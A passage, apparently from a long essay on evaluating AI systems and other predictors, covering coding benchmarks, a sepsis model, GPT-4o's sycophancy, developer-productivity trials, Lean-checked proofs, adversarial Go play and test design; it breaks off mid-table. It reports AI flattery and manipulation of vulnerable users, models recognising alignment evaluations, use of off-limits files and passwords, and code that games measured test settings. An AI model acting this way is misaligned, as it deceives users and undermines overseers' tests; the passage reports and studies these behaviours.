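Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, has tried to write these standards down. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, listing what they would insist on before merging a change. Some requirements are ordinary tests. Others check that a change touches only the files it needs to, or that the agent's own tests fail on the unrepaired code. A language model judges style and design. A change that misses any essential requirement scores zero.

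One task asked for a single function to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used its new function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The program printed the right text, so a test of its output would have passed. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would move, and the rest would still go to the error output. The maintainer's criteria ruled out splitting a warning this way.

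Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and 43% more essential requirements than the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the old version and 45.5% on the new one, while Kimi K3, an open model, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The new tasks are harder, so lower scores don't mean the models had overfitted the old ones. But the old version made the models look more alike than they are. Eight models scored within 11 points of each other on it, and the same eight are spread over 28 points on the new version. Two weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%.

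FrontierCode is still a proxy for maintainers' decisions. No maintainer reads the new submissions, and if a developer trained models against the same criteria, those criteria would become an internal test. Actual merge decisions aren't a perfect standard either. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's audits kept finding cases the original had missed. One audit found a security vulnerability in code a project had accepted.

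### Paid work, judged against a professional's

Code is unusual in having tests. For animation, architecture or product design, someone has to look at the result. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished projects, mostly by buying samples of past work from freelancers. Half had taken a professional at least 11.5 hours. Each includes the written brief, any files needed for the job, and the professional's finished work.

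An AI agent receives the brief and the files. Three people compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The agent's *automation rate* is the share of projects on which it succeeds.

In October 2025, the best agent had a rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. Many of the failures were obvious, such as an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a rate of 41.3%, or nearly 100 projects, for Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21% in the same comparison. The 2.5% therefore measured the agents of late 2025 and was not evidence of a lasting gap between benchmarks and real work. METR's results on merging come from models of the same period or earlier, so they may not hold for newer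 models either.

The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working on a team, and projects whose results take time to appear. Its judges imagined being the client and spent an average of 11 minutes on each project. A real client might find out only during construction that a floor plan doesn't work.

The judges in the original study agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but nearly everything they saw was a failure. Two judges who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. High agreement in 2025 therefore doesn't show how well judges can separate good work from nearly good work, an ability that matters far more at a success rate of 41%. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex.

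### A sepsis alarm in an outside hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, offered a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis. The usual measure of such a model is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

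Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical center and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the results per 1,000 stays were roughly as follows.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
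|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

About one alert in eight was for a patient who had or would develop sepsis, and the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

A later study from Michigan, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), suggests one reason the model could look better than it was. Its predictions seemed accurate over a whole hospital stay, but they were close to chance when the researchers counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection in the blood. The model had probably been picking up signs that the doctors already suspected sepsis, and a warning is least useful at that point.

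Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by the time Wong and colleagues published, but its wide use was not evidence that it worked. A busy doctor who saw a false alarm, or treated a patient the model had missed, could not easily tell how often the model made such errors. Measuring that required comparing the model's scores with what happened to thousands of patients. In 2022, STAT, a medical news outlet, reported that Epic had revised the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

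### When users' approval becomes the score

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings come from people with real questions, and a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that it had trained using the ratings as an additional reward. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

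OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025). It believes the ratings, which can favor agreeable answers, weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI didn't report an experiment that separated them, so exactly how much the ratings contributed is uncertain.

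Training on user ratings favors pleasant answers, which is a case of Goodhart's law. A user who asks whether to quit a job can tell at once whether the answer is pleasant, but may not know for a year whether the advice was good.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured flattery and decided to trust the users' response. The trial had a proper comparison group, but it measured much the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded, so flattery raised both the training reward and the trial results.

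Averages can also hide harm to a minority. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from users simulated by language models. Even when only 2% of these users responded well to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. A random sample of 50 conversations would have about a one-in-three chance of including no such user. Because the users were simulated, the study shows that training can produce this behavior, but not how often it does so in a commercial product.

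### Did the tool help, or did people only feel that it did?

Users can be wrong about whether a tool helps them, even when the tool has not been trained on their opinions. METR tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do on projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR then randomly assigned each task to be done either with AI tools allowed or without them. Most developers who used AI chose Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

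Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2 to 39%).

A company that gave these developers the tools and only asked for their opinion would have recorded a success. It couldn't have caught the mistake by measuring finishing times alone, because nobody can see how long the same task would have taken without AI. Random assignment makes the two groups of tasks alike on average, so a difference in time is due to either chance or the tools.

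In *Research Update*, METR's agent worked alone on tasks from two of the projects in this trial. METR thinks those results help explain the slowdown. If AI writes code that works but isn't fit to merge, the developer has to spend time bringing it up to standard.

*We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports on a new trial that METR began in August 2025. Developers who had also been in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include a slowdown, and METR considers both results unreliable.

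The problem was the comparison group. Some developers wouldn't join a study that made them do half their tasks without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who joined, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. If AI helped most with those tasks, the trial would underestimate its benefit. METR thinks developers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but its trial couldn't establish how much more. When people refuse to work without a tool, it may well be very useful, but its benefit is harder to measure.

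### Other hospitals, other months

The change between METR's two trials shows that even a well-designed study of real use covers only certain people, tools and months. The Epic model is a clearer example because several groups studied it in different places. Lyons and colleagues (2023) measured its AUC at nine hospitals in one American network and found values from 0.55 to 0.73. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and with sicker patients. A test at only the best of the nine hospitals would have given a much more favorable result than a test at only the worst, even though each result would have been accurate for its own hospital.

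Conditions also change within one hospital. Wong and another group of colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts at 24 hospitals around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The model may have been as accurate as before, since hospitals had canceled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. But nurses and doctors had to deal with many more alerts per patient, and they could not have learned from a trial the year before whether to trust those alerts.

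Unlike a sepsis score, an AI model may recognize a test and behave differently in use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic acknowledges this makes their behavior in real settings harder to predict. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a check on whether it behaves as its developers intend. Suspicion doesn't always change behavior, but it weakens reassuring results, such as Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 used off-limits files or passwords in 3.1% of more than 1,800 test scenarios,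 compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This is a reason to build evaluations from real user traffic, which should look less like a test.

### An independent outcome and a comparison

Testing a product with real users is most informative when the outcome played no part in selecting the product and researchers can compare the product with an alternative. OpenAI had a comparison for its GPT-4o update, since some users received the new version and others kept the old one, but the outcome was too close to the training signal. Wong and colleagues had an independent outcome, because patients' scores didn't determine whether they developed sepsis. But they didn't compare patients treated with and without the alerts, so their study can't show whether the alerts saved lives.

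METR's 2025 trial met both conditions. Nobody had selected the AI tools for how much time they saved these 16 developers, and random assignment provided a comparison with working without the tools. The trial was small and the tools are now obsolete, but it could show that the developers had drawn the wrong conclusion from their own experience with them.

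## When is an internal check sufficient?

Some claims can be checked without users or a laboratory. If an AI system finds a valid proof of a theorem after a million failed attempts, the failures don't make the proof less conclusive, and the optimizer's curse doesn't apply.

Suppose a test passes a false candidate with probability ε, independently each time. The chance that at least one of n false candidates gets through is

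1 − (1 − ε)^n.

If ε, the chance that a false candidate passes, is one in a million, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a million false candidates passes. If ε is exactly 0, none will pass however many are tested. Adaptive reuse does no harm either, because even a search that uses every earlier verdict can't get a false candidate past the test. An internal test with ε = 0 is as good as an external one, as long as it covers the whole claim.

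### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematics comes closest to meeting both conditions. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, this checking requires a computer.

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and ended up "99% sure" of it. This gave Hales a personal reason to want the proof checked by machine, a project he announced in 2003 and finished in 2014.

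Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker. It treats a proof as a kind of program, so a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B. Lean rejects any attempt to give that function a proof of something other than A, much as other languages reject a program that tries to divide a number by a word.

People and AI models write Lean proofs in shorthand. A large program, the elaborator, expands the shorthand into elementary steps, and a much smaller one, the kernel, checks every step. Nobody has to trust the elaborator or the AI model that wrote the shorthand, because the expanded proof still has to pass the kernel.

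### What the kernel doesn't check

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained how to read claims of this kind in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes Buzzard's four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
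4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

The first is the hardest to automate, because a person has to read the formal statement and decide whether it says what mathematicians mean. Some mistakes show up during the search, since a statement that is too strong may be false and then can't be proved. But if the statement is too weak, the search succeeds despite the mistake. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and is about the easiest candidate to find and prove correct. The kernel would be right to accept the proof. The one-transaction schedule that won AdaEvolve's search similarly met a requirement that was too weak.

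The third question is whether the proof has hidden assumptions. Lean lets an author declare a new axiom, or write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Both are useful in unfinished work, but a proof that relies on either establishes nothing by itself. A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any "sorry". noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that some shortcuts also hand part of the checking to Lean's compiler, which is much larger than the kernel and must then be trusted too.

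Sometimes the Lean code is sound but proves a different result from the one the paper announces. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written with AI, around 45% of them with some Lean code. A Mastodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Buzzard's estimate that in about 38 of 290 cases, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is an impressive corollary from the paper rather than the conjecture itself.

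The written argument can also differ from the checked one. Torres describes an October 2026 paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the Lean proof in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof published with it. A Lean check of one argument for a theorem is no evidence that a different argument for the same theorem works.

### The Riemann hypothesis

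On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no readable paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number and returns another. The Riemann hypothesis is that wherever the function equals zero, the input is either one of the even numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, or a number with real part 1/2. The version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, fits on one line: if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. The formula has n + 1 because natural numbers in Lean start at 0. The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean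 must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary value there. Excluding s = 1 keeps that value from affecting the hypothesis.

Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published this formal statement of the hypothesis the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of their work on Mathlib, and specialists had examined it. The proof could be entirely internal because neither Alpöge nor Claude had chosen the wording of the statement.

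The library might still have redefined a term unnoticed somewhere in its 17 million lines, so volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and Sutherland (2026) found in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorem depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

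Several kernels then checked the proof. One of them, nanoda, is a separate implementation in another language and took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Five of the 175,187 files initially exceeded another checker's step limit, but passed when Sutherland raised it. Older versions of two further checkers returned no verdict because they didn't support one construction in the proof, and a newer version of one of them accepted it.

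Several kernels are worth having because the official one has had bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people began to worry that an agent might exploit one instead of proving its theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being asked. But the worry is reasonable, because a long enough search may find a bug if there is one, and since bugs aren't random, the same exploit will then work every time.

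Joachim Breitner, who works at the nonprofit that develops Lean, responded with con-leche, a kernel that comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof about it, under Breitner's close supervision. Claude therefore helped write both the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and one of the programs that checked it. This overlap matters much less than when a judge shares a contestant's blind spots, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and kernels by other authors also accepted the Riemann proof. The proof about con-leche assumes that set theory is free of contradictions, as does nearly all of modern mathematics.

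De Moura also mentions that the proof about con-leche doesn't rule out a bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into machine code. Breitner therefore had AI translate the program into Rust, which has a different compiler, reasoning that both compilers are very unlikely to have the same bug.

The checks establish that the hypothesis is true, but they don't explain why. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has been writing a guide to it with the help of AI models. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the 265-page draft as reducing the hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which the draft proves outright.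 Progress on shortening the proof has been faster. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version with about 76,000 lines, and six kernels accepted it.

### An exactly correct algorithm

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to write and revise programs and keeps those that score well on automatic tests. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) reports that the system found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications, even when the numbers are complex. The best general method until then, which Volker Strassen published in 1969, needs 49.

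Strassen's basic trick is for 2×2 matrices. The top right entry of the product is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Strassen gets it by adding two products that the method also uses elsewhere:

a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂.

Multiplying out the brackets makes the two terms with a₁₁b₂₂ cancel, leaving the right answer. This holds for all numbers, so the method doesn't need to be tested on sample matrices.

The same check works for AlphaEvolve's algorithm, but it takes longer. The product matrix has 16 entries, and each could contain any of the 256 products of an entry from the first matrix with an entry from the second. That makes 4,096 coefficients, of which 64 must equal 1 and the rest 0. A computer can verify all of them exactly in a moment. The search used approximate arithmetic and failed an enormous number of times, but neither fact casts doubt on the result.

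The check covers the algorithm's correctness but not its speed. One fewer multiplication in 49 saves about 2%, and the saving grows when programmers apply the method repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks of a large matrix. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, six levels would save about 12% of the multiplications compared with Strassen's method. But methods of this kind also need extra additions, move more data through memory and tend to increase rounding errors, and many modern chips have circuits built for the ordinary method. For matrices of real numbers, the complex coefficients add more work, since one complex multiplication takes at least three real ones. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) soon found a version that needs no complex numbers, but finding out its speed still requires running it on a machine.

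Novikov and colleagues did measure speed for a different product of AlphaEvolve, a rule for splitting large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit Google's chips. They collected the matrix sizes that users needed, used half of them in the search and tested the rule on the other half. The rule made the multiplication program 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, results that algebra could not have shown.

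### Programs with a full specification

A proof can also cover ordinary software if someone writes down exactly what it should do. For the sorting program, a full specification requires the output to be in order and to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. A proof that the program meets this specification would cover every list, including the winter temperatures that the original test script could never have produced.

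*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes tools that translate cryptographic code in real use from Rust into Lean, where AI systems prove that the translation meets a mathematical specification. Lean's kernel checks every proof, so the AI systems can fail to find a proof but can't get an invalid one accepted. The kernel doesn't check the translation, however, and if that were wrong, the proof would be about a different program. A specification that covers only the output also leaves out how long the code takes to run, which attackers can sometimes use to work out a secret key.

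Amazon took a less laborious approach with Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean's developers, Amazon's engineers proved security properties of a model of Cedar, then ran the model and the production code on the same inputs to see whether their results matched. The proofs cover every input to the model, but the evidence for the production code is weaker because the engineers compared it with the model only on the inputs they tried.

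### Exact rules and missing opponents

The board game Go has exact rules, and a computer can score a finished game without error. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mainly by playing against itself and plays better than any human professional. Even such a reliable training signal does not guarantee that a program has no serious weakness.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their first successful attack made KataGo pass too early and lose on a technicality of the computer scoring rules. After they blocked that attack, a new attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. The attacker let KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring of KataGo's stones around that group. KataGo rated the ring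 as safe until it was too late to save it.

The attacker won without playing good Go in general. But Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned its strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without a computer's help during play.

Every score in KataGo's training was correct, but its opponents were copies of itself, which seldom built such rings deliberately, so its misjudgment rarely lost it games. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defenses: training on positions built by hand to show the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the old attacks, but a newly trained attacker still won roughly 80 to 90% of its games against each defense. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were new versions of the ring.

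Exact scoring can support a claim about all opponents only if the check covers all of them. Schaeffer and colleagues (2007) did this for checkers in *Checkers Is Solved*. They worked through enough positions to prove that neither side can force a win, and their program has a reply to anything an opponent might do. Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, far too many for the same approach. The next best option is to train an attacker, which can prove that a program has a weakness. But when an attacker fails, a better one might still succeed.

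### Can a simulator act as a verifier?

Bisht and colleagues point out that a proof checker such as Lean gives a result within seconds, while calculating a material's stability takes hours and gives only a proxy, and making the material can take months. They propose using scientific simulators to provide feedback during training. An AI model would predict or design something, and a simulator of molecules or moving objects would compute what happens and score the answer. Simulators can generate far more varied problems than the published literature contains, as well as the failures missing from it.

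In support, Bisht and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Prabhudesai and others, in which training on simulated physics improved a model's answers to International Physics Olympiad problems. The training did transfer to questions written by people, but Olympiad problems are usually idealized in much the same way as the simulator, with rigid bodies and simple laws of friction. The result shows that a simulator can teach textbook physics, but not that it can teach a model to predict what a particular material will do.

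A simulator can give a wrong answer because it solves its equations inaccurately or because it solves the wrong equations. Researchers can find the first kind of error with checks inside the simulator. For example, if halving the simulated time step changes the answer, the original steps were too long. No check inside the simulator will reveal the second kind, which causes much of the reality gap in robotics.

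Bisht and colleagues' main example is the search for solid materials that carry lithium ions through a battery. A simulation that uses the wrong forces between atoms may wrongly predict that ions will move quickly through a crystal. A simulation may also leave out the boundaries between crystal grains, which slow the ions down in a real sample, or the metal threads that can grow where the material meets the electrode. A search that keeps the materials with the highest simulated scores will tend to favor those whose performance the simulator overestimates.

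A simulator can replace an experiment only if it matches measurements that nobody used to adjust it. Those measurements should be of the quantity in the claim. If the claim is about a battery component, for example, matching the conductivity of a perfect crystal isn't enough. The measurements should also cover materials like those the search will choose, since a simulator that is accurate on familiar compounds may not be accurate on unfamiliar ones.

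When the aim is to choose between candidates, a simulator's average error matters less than whether it ranks them correctly. A simulator that predicts twice the true conductivity for every material still ranks them correctly. One that is off by only 10%, too high for some materials and too low for others, can easily misrank two whose conductivities differ by 5%.

Even when a simulator's predictions agree well with measurements, some of its recommendations may fail. If researchers make 20 materials, chosen at random from those the simulator recommends, and all 20 behave as predicted, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still 14%. This estimate applies only to that batch of recommendations, so researchers need new measurements if the search moves to a new family of materials.

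Simulation is much easier when it stays close to recorded data. AlphaEvolve also produced a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers, using a simulator that replayed past workloads. Google then introduced the rule across those centers, and Novikov and colleagues report that measurements there confirmed the simulated gain, an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The simulator only had to predict how existing machines would handle jobs similar to past ones, which didn't require predicting any new physics.

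### How much of the claim does the check cover?

These cases suggest that an internal check is sufficient when passing it guarantees that the claim about the candidate is true, no matter how many other candidates failed. Otherwise, the claim needs evidence for whatever the check doesn't establish.

| Type of claim | What a pass covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a formal proof | Every case of the formal statement | Whether the statement says what people meant |
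| Code proved against a full specification | Every input, for the properties specified | Missing requirements, translation and compiler errors, speed |
| Code with sample tests | The inputs tested | All other inputs |
| Simulation | How the candidate behaves in the model | Whether the real thing behaves the same way |
| Claims about the world | The observations already made | Other people, places, materials and times |

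The first two rows also depend on the checker having no exploitable bug, so several independent kernels are useful. KataGo's training belongs in the third row because it sampled opponents, even though the rules of Go are exact. The solution of the game of checkers belongs in the first row.

The order of the rows doesn't rank how likely the claims are to be true. A chemist may have excellent reasons to believe that a reaction works, and a formal proof may establish a result of no interest. Practical claims tend to fall into several rows. If a company says that its new sorting program is correct and will shorten customers' waiting time, it can prove on a computer that the program is correct, but it has to measure the change in waiting time.

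## How should an outside test be designed and reported?

A company that wants to know whether its new sorting program shortens customers' waits could run it for a week and compare the result with the week before. If the second week happened to be quieter, the program would look better than it is. A more reliable test takes seven steps:

1. State the claim and the tasks it covers.
2. Fix the candidate and the analysis.
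3. Choose test conditions that the system behind the candidate could neither see nor guess.
4. Measure the quality that matters, not only correctness.
5. Compare the candidate with a strong alternative.
6. Test once.
7. Publish the result, even if the candidate fails.

### Deciding what to test

"The new program is faster" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which lists the program must sort. The company could instead claim that the program cuts the time its database spends sorting on an ordinary weekday. That claim specifies the task distribution, so a random sample of weekday sorting jobs is a fair test. A hand-picked sample would test something else. For example, the famous problems that AI has solved show what it can do in mathematics but not how often it succeeds. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tests language models on randomly sampled conjectures from recent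 papers.

The company then freezes the program and writes down which measure will decide the result, how large a gain counts and which runs it will exclude. If it made these choices after seeing the data, it could easily find an analysis that favored the new program. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, showed how much such choices can change a result by simulating 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift toward a number seen just before. The versions differed in the language model, the instructions, the question and the treatment of extreme answers, among other things. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none at all, or the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and reported a consistent human-like bias.

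An AI research system can commit to a plan too. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a contract for each stage of a project, listing the code, comparisons and files the stage must produce. In the paper's own audit of projects in three fields, 3.6% to 16.7% of the claims the system had accepted didn't match the sources, code or experiments behind them. Three other systems had higher rates in every comparison. The system also keeps better records of its sources and designs, so we can't tell from the audit how much the contracts helped.

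### Conditions that a model can't guess

Gallego drew six design rules from the kernel searches in *Gaming Without an Attacker*. One is to check the task description for leaks like those in the cryptography tasks. Another is to assume that a model already knows any setting from a short public list. If an encryption standard allows only three sizes, a model that has read the standard can write special code for each size without seeing the test, so a pass doesn't show that its method works on anything new.

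A short list makes a poor test when the claim goes beyond the list, but sometimes the list is the whole task. If users will only need those three sizes, writing special code for each is good engineering, and the test should cover all three. Opus did this for one hash function, tuning every permitted width equally, and its program was still 6% faster than the original on the hidden setting.

Gallego's more informative tests changed what a model couldn't look up, such as how the data were distributed or how heavily a program used a shared routine. Changing sizes can also work if the new values aren't obvious. GPT-5.5's program for simulating a magnet had special code for grids 256, 1,024 and 2,048 cells wide. The hidden grid was 1,536 cells wide, which isn't a power of two, and the program ran on it at 0.88 times the original speed.

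Instructions that forbid special cases don't help, because a program can follow their wording and still single out the measured settings. Searching the code for branches that check for particular values takes little effort, and it flagged every program that had gamed the test in this way. But it couldn't flag the program that slowed down because of a lookup table, or the one that gave wrong output because a constant was off by 5 in about 8.6 billion.

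Chip makers have begun to offer tests of this kind. AMD's *Evaluate kernels on held-out shapes* (2026) describes a tool that runs the original and optimized kernels on new input sizes after a search has finished. The tool keeps these sizes out of the shared code, but it gets them from an AI coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex. If the same model wrote the kernel, it may well generate the same sizes for the test as it did when writing the kernel. Sizes from customers' records would be harder for the model to predict.

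### Measuring the right thing against a strong alternative

Another of Gallego's rules is to measure performance on the hidden setting as well as correctness. Of the nine programs that gave special treatment to the measured settings, eight produced correct output on the hidden setting but ran slower than the original, so they would have passed a test of correctness alone. AMD's tool reports both whether the output is right and how much of the speedup remains.

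It also helps to score a quality that the search wasn't told to improve. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built models of how people play a word game. Players are idle most of the time, so a model can do well on one standard measure while giving little probability to rarer actions, such as forming a word. The researchers told each agent to optimize one measure, then scored its model on both that measure and a second one, using games the agent had never seen.

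A candidate that outperforms a weak baseline may have little value. The sorting program should be compared with the best standard library, not only with the code the search started from. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate system that evolves programs, with two simpler methods. The simplest asked a language model for many separate programs and kept the best. The other also showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully. With a budget of $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems, the first method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four and the second did so on six.

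The systems being compared also need the same instructions. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve found its best known result in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in only one of three without them. If only one system in a comparison had such hints, readers would wrongly credit its search method for gains that came from the experts' knowledge.

In a separate experiment, several methods searched for ways to organize a model's work on competition mathematics. Every search picked a design that did worse on test problems than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. However, *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) found that the two simple methods from Gideoni and colleagues did worse than the elaborate systems in the three areas it examined, and it proposed another simple method that kept up with those systems. The strongest alternative therefore depends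 on the task and can change within months.

### One test, with every result

Testing once means drawing one conclusion from each set of test data, but that conclusion can be based on many runs. An AI agent may succeed on one run of a task and fail on another, so a claim about the agent needs repeated runs, planned in advance. He and colleagues ran each of 144 combinations of agents, tasks and settings only once, and acknowledge that repeated runs would have given more stable conclusions.

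If the sorting program fails and the company revises it, the company will need a new sample of jobs to test the revised program, so it should set one aside at the start.

Publishing failures shows readers how often candidates transfer. Gallego's last rule is to publish the cause of each failure too. The 30% failure rate for kernels, for example, includes some harmless failures and omits programs that passed with code written for a leaked setting.

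### An example from mathematics

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, follows most of these steps. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project collected ten problems from mathematicians' own research. The contributors had solved each problem but hadn't published the proof, so no AI model could have read it. They agreed not to work for AI companies during the project, and to discuss the problems only with AI services that kept no data.

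The organizers ran four AI systems themselves. Each had one attempt at the ten problems and a limit of 24 hours. The organizers then gave the solutions random animal names, and two or three expert referees graded each one without knowing which system had written it. The systems' teams had all agreed beforehand to let the organizers publish the code, solutions and logs.

Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that needed no more than minor revisions. That figure combines four systems, so it isn't any one system's score. The organizers had first tried the problems on several models and used only ones that none of those models solved within half an hour, so the figure also doesn't estimate how often AI can solve research problems in general.

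The project uses new problems for each round, which avoids adaptive reuse. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the results of the third round, published in October 2026. ProofCouncil did best, solving nine of ten problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and a system built on open models solved none.

### Filtering with a cheap test first

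First Proof needed 30 expert referees for 39 solutions, and few projects can arrange that much expert review for every candidate. Suppose again that a search produces 1,000 candidates, of which 10 are good. An internal test costs $1 and an external test costs $500. Each test passes 80% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones, and their errors are independent.

| | Internal test first | External test for all |
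|---|---|---|
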